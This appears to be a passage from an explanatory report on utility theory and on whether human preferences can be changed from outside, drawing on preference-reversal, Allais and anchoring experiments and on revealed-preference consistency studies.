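# Utility functions as a model of human motivation, and whether they can be edited from outside

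## What a utility function is and what it would mean to edit one

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome always gets the higher number. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, decision theorists use them to work out what a rational person would choose, and designers of artificial agents sometimes write one down and build the agent to pursue whatever scores highest. When a utility function is used to model human motivation, a person who takes coffee over tea is described as behaving as if she had compared two numbers and chosen the larger. Philosophers and economists have argued since the late nineteenth century about whether anything in the person corresponds to the numbers. The question matters in practice because drugs, electrodes and well-aimed questions can all change what people choose, and it is often unclear whether they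 change what a person wants or only what she believes, what she can get, or how carefully she chooses.

### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function is based on preferences. A person or an artificial agent has a preference when they rank one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes preferences as subjective, because each belongs to an agent, and comparative, because each relates two things. "Anna prefers coffee to tea" therefore states a preference, while "Anna likes coffee" does not. If she ranks the two equally, she is indifferent between them.

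Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent considers coffee at least as good as tea, and tea at least as good as water, the agent also considers coffee at least as good as water. Real preferences can violate both conditions. They can be incomplete because someone who knows which of five dishes she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four, or because people can't compare some outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

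The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer gives her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes she will keep paying however much she has already lost, but a sensible collector might stop.

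If Anna prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 reproduce her ranking. So do 9, 4 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and −5. Any increasing transformation, which turns larger numbers into larger numbers, preserves the ranking, so the sizes of the gaps between the numbers mean nothing. Economists call such a function ordinal. If the set of outcomes is finite and the preferences are complete and transitive, a utility function always exists, because each outcome can be scored by the number of outcomes it is at least as good as. With infinitely many outcomes, one may not exist. For example, a person might always prefer the bundle with more wine and compare the bread only when the wine is equal. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers reproduces them if the quantities can vary continuously.

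### Gambles and the size of the gaps

To give meaning to the gaps between utilities, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over gambles in their 1944 book. *VNM Theorem*, an explanatory page on the forum LessWrong, lists their four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the same as before but apply to gambles. Continuity means that if Anna ranks tea between coffee and water, some gamble between coffee and water is exactly as good to her as tea for certain. Independence means that if two gambles are identical except that one has a 30 per cent chance of coffee where the other has a 30 per cent chance of tea, she prefers the first gamble exactly when she prefers coffee to tea.

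Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms ranks gambles by their expected utility, the average of the utilities of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For a gamble L that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ,

U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A proof of this kind, that choices obeying certain rules can be described as maximising some utility function, is a representation theorem.

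Continuity also gives a way to measure u. An observer can set water at 0 and coffee at 1, then look for the gamble between them that Anna finds exactly as good as tea. If that gamble has a 60 per cent chance of coffee, tea has utility 0.6. If the observer had set water at 30 and coffee at 130, tea would have utility 90. Any other function v that represents her preferences must give tea the value v(water) + 0.6 × [v(coffee) − v(water)], so v equals a × u + b for some positive a and some b. The observer chooses the zero point and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and Anna's preferences determine everything else.

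An example in Thoma's *Decision Theory* shows why expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes. A person is deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. Her utilities are 200 if the boat proves seaworthy, 20 if it does not, and 100 for staying at home. At even odds, the boat has an expected utility of 110, so she should go. Doubling every utility and adding 30 keeps the boat ahead, by 250 to 230. Taking square roots instead puts the boat behind, at about 9.3 against 10 for staying. Both changes preserve the order of the three outcomes, so an ordinal utility function cannot distinguish between them.

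The numbers still do not measure pleasure or wellbeing. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay from the same forum, reserves the word "welfare" for how well off a person is. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that most economists would regard it as meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. The probabilities need interpreting too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, while Frank Ramsey before them and Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey after them used the agent's own degrees of belief. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, an observer has to infer both the agent's beliefs and the agent's utilities from the same choices.

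### How utility stopped meaning pleasure

The word "utility" once referred to a feeling. *The transformations of utility theory* (Witt, 2016) begins with Jeremy Bentham, whose 1789 treatise equated utility with happiness. Bentham listed fourteen sorts of pleasure and twelve of pain, and treated them as quantities that an outside observer could add up and even express in money. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons, who wanted a calculus for economics, combined them into one undifferentiated feeling and declared that other people's feelings could not be known. Early in the twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto concluded that economists should confine themselves to rankings, since nobody could measure pleasure accurately. John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in 1934 and argued for dropping quantities of utility from economics entirely, though the rankings they kept were still in people's minds.

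In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed doing without the mind as well, by defining preference through choice. He mainly required that choices be consistent, so that a shopper who picks one basket when she could have had another does not also pick the other when she could have had the first. Witt reports critics' objection that an economist who reconstructs a shopper's preferences from her purchases has to assume the purchases are consistent, and the only evidence for that assumption is the same purchases. Amartya Sen wondered whether the approach was more than an "elaborate pun". When von Neumann and Morgenstern made utility quantitative again, they derived the quantities from preferences over gambles, so their utility has little in common with Bentham's apart from the name.

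### A cause of choice or a summary of it

This history left two readings of a utility function that are still in use. Dietrich and List illustrate them with Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. He prefers to drink coffee, and he believes that the café has some and the office has none. On the mental reading, which they defend, the preference and the belief are real states of Franz that cause him to walk to the café, though they are unobservable in roughly the way electrons are. On the behavioural reading, they are only a short description of what Franz does. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made the most combative modern case for the behavioural reading in 2008, under the name "mindless economics".

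People with opposite preferences can make the same choice if their beliefs differ, which is a problem for the strict behavioural view that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice. In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, Guala imagines two diners at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent is there because he likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed. An economist can tell their preferences apart by finding out what each man believes, but a belief is the kind of hidden state that strict behaviourists hoped to do without.

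The readings differ on whether utility can be edited directly. If utility is a mental state that causes choice, changing that state while leaving beliefs and options alone should lead to different choices. If utility is a summary of Anna's choices, it can be changed only by changing those choices, just as a statistician cannot make groceries cheaper by typing a lower figure into the price index. On this reading, "the drug changed her utility function" means "after she took the drug, a different function described what she chose". That can be true and worth knowing, but it doesn't explain how the drug changed her choices.

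Some possible changes would count as changes on only one of the two readings. Suppose someone halved the odds Anna gives to rain against sunshine and doubled how much every prize matters to her when it rains. Anna would have changed in two ways on the mental reading but not at all on the behavioural one, because her ranking of bets on the weather would stay the same. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft paper on when two such descriptions of a person amount to the same thing, makes the general point that representations determining the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent.

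Philosophers have not settled which reading is right. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mental reading is better for describing agents and that the behavioural reading is indispensable for advising them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists even where the aim is to explain a choice by what the person thought and wanted. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises an objection to this position, which is that if utility merely measures choice, it cannot be used to explain what causes choice. The objection is especially relevant here because an edit is an attempt to cause something.

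Guala's view falls between these two and is probably the most useful for the cases that follow. He treats a preference as a disposition, like fragility or solubility. Given certain beliefs and circumstances, the agent chooses a certain way, but what underlies the disposition can vary. In one of his examples, Tony falls ill after eating a pepperoni pizza. He refuses the next one because his stomach lurches, the one after because he remembers being ill and thinks it over, and a third out of habit. In all three cases he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza, but changing that preference would require a different method each time. In another example, a hiring committee's majority votes rank Smith over Jones, Jones over Brown and Brown over Smith. To remove the cycle, the university has to change the voting rule rather than work on the members' reasoning, since none of them need be confused.

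Dietrich and List distinguish mental states from the brain processes that underlie them, so a researcher who alters a brain signal that rises with how much a person values something still has to show that the person's preference has changed.

### The function that fits everything

All this assumes that it means something to say that a person has a utility function. One objection is that it means nothing, because we can construct a utility function for anything, even a stone lying in a field. For example, if a function assigns 1 to Anna's entire life, exactly as she lives it, and 0 to every other life she might have led, then Anna maximises it perfectly.

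The objection also arises in more ordinary cases. *Altruism and morality*, a 2025 essay on utility maximisation, considers a person who chooses an option worth $4 over one worth $5. An economist can always preserve the theory by adding that she enjoys losing or likes to see others win. Thoma shows that transitivity can be protected in the same way. Suppose Anna's preferences among coffee, tea and water form a cycle. The cycle disappears if "coffee when the alternative is tea" and "coffee when the alternative is water" count as different options. The philosopher John Broome proposes a rule against removing cycles by drawing distinctions that no rational person could care about.

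A more practical reply is to accept the point about whole histories but require a function that could have failed to fit. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a forum post sceptical of the practice, grants that some enormously complicated function would always fit a person, but argues that what matters is which model is most useful. A commenter answers that a model is worth using if it predicts better than its rivals, and that simple economics does so when it predicts that people buy less of a thing as its price goes up.

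A restricted utility function can rule out most patterns of choice. Suppose a person chooses between every pair from a list of ten drinks, 45 choices in all, with no ties allowed. There are about 35 trillion ways to answer, and only 3,628,800 of them, roughly one in ten million, agree with some ranking of the drinks. A person whose answers all fit a ranking has therefore passed a severe test, provided that the experimenter fixed the list beforehand and did not split "coffee" into separate options afterwards. With three drinks the test is weak, because six of the eight possible patterns fit a ranking.

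Defining the outcomes still takes judgement. Erna, a dinner guest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes one when there is also an orange. Her choices look inconsistent if the outcome is described as "an apple", but merely polite if the apple she declines is described as "the last piece of fruit". The modeller therefore has to include some detail about circumstances. The model remains testable if the modeller chooses that detail before seeing the choices, then uses the function to predict choices that weren't used to build it.

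Without some such restriction, nobody could ever show that an edit had taken place. A function that values coffee highly until the first of March and hardly at all from then on fits Anna's choices before and after any treatment she has on that date, and according to that function her preferences never changed. George Stigler and Gary Becker put forward a serious version of this idea in 1977, and it has been very influential in economics. They argued that addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising, which all look like changes of taste, could be explained by stable preferences together with changing prices and incomes. This may be a fruitful research strategy, and it becomes empty only if no possible behaviour would make its users give it up.

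### Why Anna stopped buying coffee

Every weekday Anna buys a coffee at the station for three euros. Suppose paying for a good cup has utility 10 for her, paying for a bad cup has 0, and keeping her money and going without has 6. She thinks nine cups in ten are good, so buying has an expected utility of 9, and she therefore buys. One week she stops, and there are at least four explanations.

She may have heard that the kiosk has changed its beans, and now expect only half the cups to be good. The expected utility of buying drops to 5, so she keeps her money. Her utilities haven't changed, and a free sample of good coffee could bring her back. Many apparent changes in preference are changes in belief like this one. A person who learns that fluoride protects teeth comes to prefer fluoride toothpaste, though she dislikes toothache no more than before.

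Or the kiosk has doubled its price. Anna now faces outcomes she never had to consider before, a good cup for six euros or a bad one for six euros. If each is worth 3.5 less to her than the same cup at the old price, the expected utility of buying is 5.5. Her options have changed, and she will buy from the kiosk again when the price goes back down to three euros.

Or she may like coffee less than she used to. A good cup is now worth 5 to her and buying coffee is worth 4.5, and neither better information nor a return to the old price would change her choice. Her utility function has changed, but this counts as an edit only if someone else deliberately changed her preferences, rather than her beliefs or options.

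The remaining possibility is that nothing has changed and Anna didn't buy by chance. In a random utility model, the utilities include noise, so the agent chooses the better option more often than the worse one, but not always. One common version gives the probability of buying as 1/(1 + e^(−d/s)), where d is the advantage of buying, here 3, and s is the amount of noise. If s is 2, Anna buys on 82 per cent of mornings. One missed morning is therefore unremarkable, but if each morning's noise is independent, she would miss five in a row by chance in only about one in 5,000 five-morning weeks.

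Noise can also look like an edit. If s rises from 2 to 10, perhaps because Anna is short of sleep, she buys coffee on only 57 per cent of mornings, although every outcome has the same utility as before. In this model, noise alone can bring her chance of buying down towards 50 per cent but never below it, so if she regularly turns down coffee more often than she takes it, something else must have changed. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes psychological models that explain the noise. In these models, a person's attention moves from one possible consequence to another, and she acts once the case for one option is strong enough, with a weaker case being enough when she is hurried.

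Any of the four explanations could account for Anna's absence from the kiosk. To tell them apart, an observer has to change one thing at a time, such as restoring the old price or letting Anna taste the coffee first, and watch more than one choice. Asking her also helps, though her stated preference (what she says she prefers) can differ from her revealed preference (what an observer can infer from choices whose results she has to live with).

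### Four tests for an edit

The following sections use four tests to compare cases ranging from pricing experiments to the retraining of language models. The tests were devised for this report and are not established in the literature.

Fit means that a single utility function, of the restricted and predictive kind, describes the agent's choices before the edit, and that one describes them after it. If the two functions are the same, there was no edit. If no function describes the earlier choices, the intervention did not change a utility function. The fit can only be approximate, because people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in well-documented ways. *Descriptive Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers several of these violations.

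An edit is specific if it changes the intended preference and leaves the others alone. A treatment that put Anna off coffee by dulling her interest in all food and drink would not be specific. Even in theory, changing one preference can leave the place of other options unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who ranks three mustards A, B, C and then comes to like C better than A. The new order might be C, A, B or C, B, A, so anyone trying to cause this change has to decide where B goes or leave it to chance.

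A changed preference transfers if it also shows up in new kinds of choice. If Anna no longer likes coffee, she should also turn down a free cup at a meeting and bid less for a coffee machine. If she avoids only the kiosk where she was treated, she may just have picked up a habit of avoiding it. Transfer matters most on the mental reading, where a single state is assumed to lie behind many choices. It also matters to a behaviourist, because a summary of choices that covers only one situation predicts little.

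Persistence is whether the change lasts after the intervention stops. A preference that vanishes when a current is switched off may have been real while the current flowed, so a change can fail this test and still pass the others. But the person then goes back to wanting what she wanted before, and whoever made the change would have to keep intervening to maintain it.

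## Bets people price one way and choose another way

An experimenter can test whether one utility function describes a person's choices by asking about the same preference in two ways. She can ask him to pick one of two bets, and she can ask him separately how much money each bet is worth to him. If the same utilities determine both answers, he will put the higher price on the bet he picks. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic built pairs of bets for which people often put the higher price on the bet they reject.

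In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets earn almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94 a play. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that people's choices between bets depend mostly on the probabilities, while their prices depend mostly on the amounts of money. They therefore expected many people to choose the safer bet and then ask a higher price for the long shot. Psychologists and economists call this pattern preference reversal.

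### The experiments

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, spent about an hour on other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. They only imagined the gambling. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. In the second experiment, 66 students worked through 49 pairs and named the most they would pay to play each bet. The third experiment was much more careful. Fourteen students came in one at a time, played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, and answered every question three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones.

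| Experiment | Price requested | Stakes | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | Buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | Selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave subjects a reason to price honestly by using a procedure from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak that many later experimenters have also used. The subject names a price, and a random device produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for that amount, and otherwise he plays it. Asking more than the bet is worth to him can only hurt him. If a bet is worth $4 to him and he asks for $6, he loses the chance to sell it for $5.

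Some reversals would occur even if everyone had a single utility function and made occasional errors, as in a random utility model. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this explanation by assuming that people truly preferred the safer bet with probability p in both tasks, and made errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To match the data, p(1 − p) would have to be between 0.27 and 0.315, but it cannot exceed 0.25. The model comes closest at p = ½, where the two kinds of reversal are equally common whatever the error rates. In the first experiment, reversals of the expected kind were nearly fourteen times as common as the other kind. The students who reversed had also rated the strength of their preference for the safer bet just as highly as those who did not.

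This rules out a simple kind of noise, but lopsided noise could still contribute. A careless price for the safer bet can hardly rise far above $4, while a careless price for the long shot can rise towards $16. Economists are still working on the problem. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes a design that separates the setting of a choice from its content by having one group make a single choice between two lotteries and another group face the same choice as one row in a list of prices.

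In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear. They compared subjects with and without real money at stake, because people might answer carelessly when nothing depends on the answer. The reversals persisted through this and the other changes of method they tried, as Collins and James (2015) recount. Grether and Plott concluded that incentives made the effect stronger, though that conclusion depends on how one measures a reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that the casino's customers reversed as the students had.

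### Why no single function gives both answers

Suppose Anna chooses the safer bet but would sell it for $3.80, while she wants $6 for the long shot. If her prices are honest, having $3.80 is exactly as good to her as having the safer bet, and having $6 is exactly as good as having the long shot. Writing U for the utility of a bet and u for the utility of money,

u($3.80) = U(safer bet) > U(long shot) = u($6).

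She would therefore have to prefer $3.80 to $6. The derivation assumes only that each bet has one utility, that her price for the bet matches that utility, and that she prefers more money to less. It doesn't use probabilities or the independence axiom, so replacing expected utility with a more sophisticated formula for U cannot remove the contradiction.

The argument is weaker for buying prices. If Anna pays $3 to play for a $16 prize, she can gain only $13, so the price changes the bet she is pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic acknowledge in a footnote that expected utility theory therefore permits some reversals in their second experiment. But the predicted reversals were more common with selling prices, where the theory forbids them.

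Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for everything else, usually by too little. The safer bet needs only a small adjustment from $4, but the long shot needs a large one from $16, so people tend to overprice it. In the first experiment, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value on average. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the bets feature by feature. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. A larger possible loss on the long shot made more people choose the safer bet but had no effect on prices. A larger prize on the long shot raised its price relative to the safer bet's but had no effect on choices. One student who had given inconsistent answers said of his two methods that "they're two different models" and declined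 to change them.

### The Allais gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais had already found a different problem for expected utility in the early 1950s, and his example involves only choices. Imagine a lottery that draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random. Anna first chooses between gambles A and B, then between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
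| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them millionaires for certain, and also choose D, because a 10 per cent chance of $5 million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If Anna maximises expected utility, choosing A over B means that

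u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

with the prizes in millions. Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other, whatever utilities Anna attaches to the prizes and however much she dislikes risk. In the table, A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. The independence axiom requires Anna to ignore those tickets, and without them she faces the same choice both times.

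Her choices may still be reasonable. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million could be worse than winning nothing in a gamble she would probably have lost anyway. In that case, the table uses one word for two different outcomes, and describing them more precisely would make her choices consistent, as with the dinner guest and the last apple.

The Allais choices are less of a problem for the idea of a utility function than preference reversal is. Anna's choices of A and D are compatible with a complete and transitive ranking of all four gambles, so a utility function can still fit her choices, though it cannot be an expected utility.

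### Changing how the probabilities count

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 prospect theory still adds up the weighted values of outcomes but changes both the values and the weights. People value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have now. Each further dollar of gain adds less value than the one before, and losing a given sum hurts more than gaining it pleases. People also multiply each value by a decision weight π(p) instead of the probability p. Small probabilities typically get more weight than they would in expected utility, and large ones get less.

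If winning nothing has value 0, choosing A over B requires that [1 − π(0.89)]v(1) > π(0.10)v(5), and choosing D over C requires that π(0.10)v(5) > π(0.11)v(1). Both can be true if π(0.89) and π(0.11) add up to less than 1. A person with such weights gives special importance to certainty, because the weights of an event and its opposite add up to less than the weight of a sure thing.

Weighting each probability separately can make a gamble look better than a sure option that pays more. Suppose a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.15, and a gamble has ten equally likely prizes, all slightly different and all just under $100. The weights add up to 1.5, so the formula can rate the gamble above a certain $100. Kahneman and Tversky dealt with such cases by supposing that people discard obviously worse options before weighting the rest.

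John Quiggin introduced rank-dependent models in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman built them into a new version of prospect theory ten years later. These models solve the problem within the formula. The modeller ranks the prizes from best to worst and applies a weighting function w to the chance of winning at least a given amount. The weight of a prize is w of the chance of winning at least that much, minus w of the chance of winning more, so the weights always add up to 1.

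For gamble B, the $5 million prize gets weight w(0.10), the $1 million prize gets w(0.99) − w(0.10), and winning nothing gets the remaining weight. Suppose w(0.10) is 0.19, w(0.11) is 0.20 and w(0.99) is 0.91, and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.3. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.19 × 1.3 + 0.72, or about 0.97. C is worth 0.20 and D about 0.25. The model therefore predicts the common choices, A over B and D over C, because raising the chance of winning from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.09 to the weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.01.

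These models matter for editing because an intervention could change either how much a person values a prize or how much weight they give to its probability. If Anna starts buying lottery tickets after a treatment, the treatment may have made her value large prizes more or give more weight to small chances. Researchers could find out which only by offering her a series of gambles that varies the prizes and the probabilities separately.

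Neither model explains preference reversal unless something else changes between the questions, because both give each bet a single number. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, make the general point that a utility function may contain a hidden variable, such as a moving reference point, and that choices can show reversals when this variable is not fixed. For example, someone asked to sell a ticket might treat giving it up as a loss, whereas someone choosing between two tickets owns neither.

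The Allais choices also complicate the pricing experiments. Under the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure, naming a price is a gamble on what the random offer will be, and a person who violates independence may do best by naming a price different from what the bet is worth to her. Some reversals could therefore come from the pricing procedure. It cannot explain all of them, because reversals were most frequent in the first of the 1971 experiments, which had no random offer.

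### Constructed or discovered

Slovic came to think that people often have no stored preference for an experimenter to measure. He set out this view in 1995, and psychologists call it constructed preference. On this view, a person works out her answer to an unfamiliar question on the spot, and the way the question is asked affects how she does it. If she is asked for a price, she thinks in dollars and starts from a dollar amount already in front of her. Asked to choose, she looks for a good reason to take one bet over the other, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning. Anna's price and her choice are both real answers, but she formed each one in response to the question.

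Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to remove the effect, instead proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in the 1990s. It holds that people have stable tastes but are bad at acting on them in unfamiliar situations, and that practice, feedback and real stakes help them find out what they want. Some evidence supports him. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) examined incentives, repetition and feedback inside and outside markets, and Collins and James credit the study with reducing how often reversals occurred. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as one would expect of ordinary mistakes.

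Greater consistency with practice does not show which view is right, however, because someone who constructs an answer can remember it and stick to it. If practice uncovers an existing taste, people who start from different points should end up giving roughly the same answers, whereas if they are building on their first answer, an arbitrary starting point should keep affecting their later answers.

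### Prices that follow a random number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether arbitrary starting points affect what people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer counted, so either could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.09. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued the better wine above the ordinary one.

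Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If he is asked about $25, which falls inside both ranges, he could answer either way. Once he says yes for the ordinary wine, he has to say yes for the rare one too, and his later prices follow from that first answer.

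The students might have been unsure how good the wine was, so the next experiments used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, played through headphones, that people could hear in full before pricing it. Students who first considered hearing it again for 10 cents later asked for about 40 cents on average, while those who first considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and in similar proportions. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds of naming prices and often hearing the sound again.

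An auction was a harder test of Plott's hypothesis. Students first considered a price of either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid against each other in groups of six to eight for the chance to be paid for listening to sounds. Bids within each group moved closer together over the rounds, as they would if people were discovering their preferences. But the groups that had started from a dollar did not converge with those that had started from 10 cents. They earned an average of 59 cents a sound, compared with 8 cents for the others.

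The anchor could be called an edit, since the experimenters deliberately used it to change how much money the students demanded to hear the sound. But the results suggest that the edit was narrow and did not make the students dislike the sound any more than before. After one experiment, 90 students ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Those with high social security numbers had demanded $5.76 on average to hear the sound, against $3.55 for those with low numbers, but they did not rank it as any more annoying. In another experiment, the anchor had no detectable effect on whether people would rather hear the sound or put a finger in a vice, although with only 44 people the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

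The same effect appears when people trade in time instead of money. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people to trade a drink of vinegar and Gatorade against time spent listening to the sound. Those whose first question mentioned one minute would accept an average of up to 82 seconds of sound to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those whose question mentioned three minutes. In a later essay, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they conclude that if people do not reliably know what they like, economists cannot assume that voluntary trades make them better off.

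The size of the anchoring effect outside the original experiments remains uncertain. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, also reported what they considered a failed replication and used it to argue for caution about striking first findings in general. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, argued that those results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Anchoring has held up much better when people estimate facts than when they price goods. The 2003 experiments are good evidence that a random number can affect the prices people give, but the threefold differences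 in the first experiment are probably a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

### Consistency within one kind of question

Economists who believe in stable preferences have their own evidence from experiments that ask people to divide a budget many times at different prices. People usually buy less of a thing when its price rises, but this is weak evidence because, as Gary Becker pointed out in 1962, shoppers who picked at random among the things they could afford would do the same. A better test is whether people's choices contradict each other.

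Suppose Anna has 100 tokens to spend on points in two accounts, X and Y. X points cost one token each and Y points cost two, and she buys 20 X points and 40 Y points. She could have bought 40 X points and 20 Y points for only 80 tokens, so she seems to prefer what she bought. The prices then swap, and she buys 40 X points and 20 Y points, although her first purchase would now cost only 80 tokens. The two purchases imply opposite preferences, which violates Samuelson's requirement of consistency. The generalised axiom of revealed preference also rules out contradictions that involve more than two choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of such choices satisfies the axiom exactly when it fits some utility function that always increases with more points.

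Choi and colleagues gave 25 problems like this to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. At the end, the computer picked one problem and one of its two accounts at random and paid the person a quarter of a euro for each point there. The consistency score, also due to Afriat, is based on how far the budgets must shrink to remove every contradiction. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. Anna's two purchases score 0.8, because her contradiction disappears when each budget shrinks by 20 per cent. The Dutch average was 0.881. In an earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though they faced 50 problems and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

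These scores mean that one utility function comes close to fitting most people's choices, at least among budgets. They don't mean that the function is sensible or that people maximise expected utility. Someone who put every point into account X, whatever the price, would score a perfect 1. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever X was more expensive, she could have had more points at the same odds by choosing Y. When Choi and colleagues tested for such cases by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts and prices swapped, the average score fell to 0.733.

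The scores seem to measure something that matters outside the experiment. Among households with similar incomes and education, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. The association held in several checks, but it does not prove that choosing consistently made anyone richer.

A high score also cannot show that the preferences existed before the experiment. Choi and colleagues note that people may be consistent because they follow a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem. Ariely and colleagues argue that someone who remembered all her past choices and never contradicted them would satisfy the axiom perfectly, even if her first choice had been arbitrary. The 25 budget problems also all involve the same kind of choice, so a person could pass every one and still put a higher price on a long shot than on the safer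 bet she would choose over it.

### Which answer an editor would change

After the third of the 1971 experiments, the experimenter tried to talk eleven of the students out of their reversals. He pointed out the inconsistency, and if that failed, he described a money pump like the stamp dealer's. With Anna's prices, he could sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safer bet, then buy that bet back from her for $3.80, gaining $2.20 each round. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

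The nine who gave way were responding to an argument about consistency, which gives no more reason to change the price than to change the choice. Anna could remove her contradiction by lowering her price for the long shot to $3.50 or by choosing the long shot instead. A treatment could make either change, and a single utility function would then fit both her answers. If it lowered her price, someone who takes choices as the true measure of preference would say it had corrected a pricing mistake and left her preference alone, while someone who takes prices as the true measure would say it had made her want the long shot less.

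An editor therefore has to say which way of asking defines the preference before changing anything, and then check the other way as well. A utility function can fit people quite well within a single kind of question. But if the editor measured one kind of answer before the treatment and another kind afterwards, Anna would appear to have changed her mind about the two bets even if the treatment had done nothing.

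## Whether the same person's tastes stay the same over years

Anyone who measures a preference before and after a treatment needs to know how much the preference would have changed without it. Many people come to enjoy music they once found dull, and smokers who quit can come to hate the smell of cigarettes. If tastes often change like this, a difference between the two measurements is weak evidence that the treatment worked. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes hardly change and are much alike from person to person. They explained apparent changes in taste by accumulated experience as well as by prices and incomes.

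### Growing fond of music

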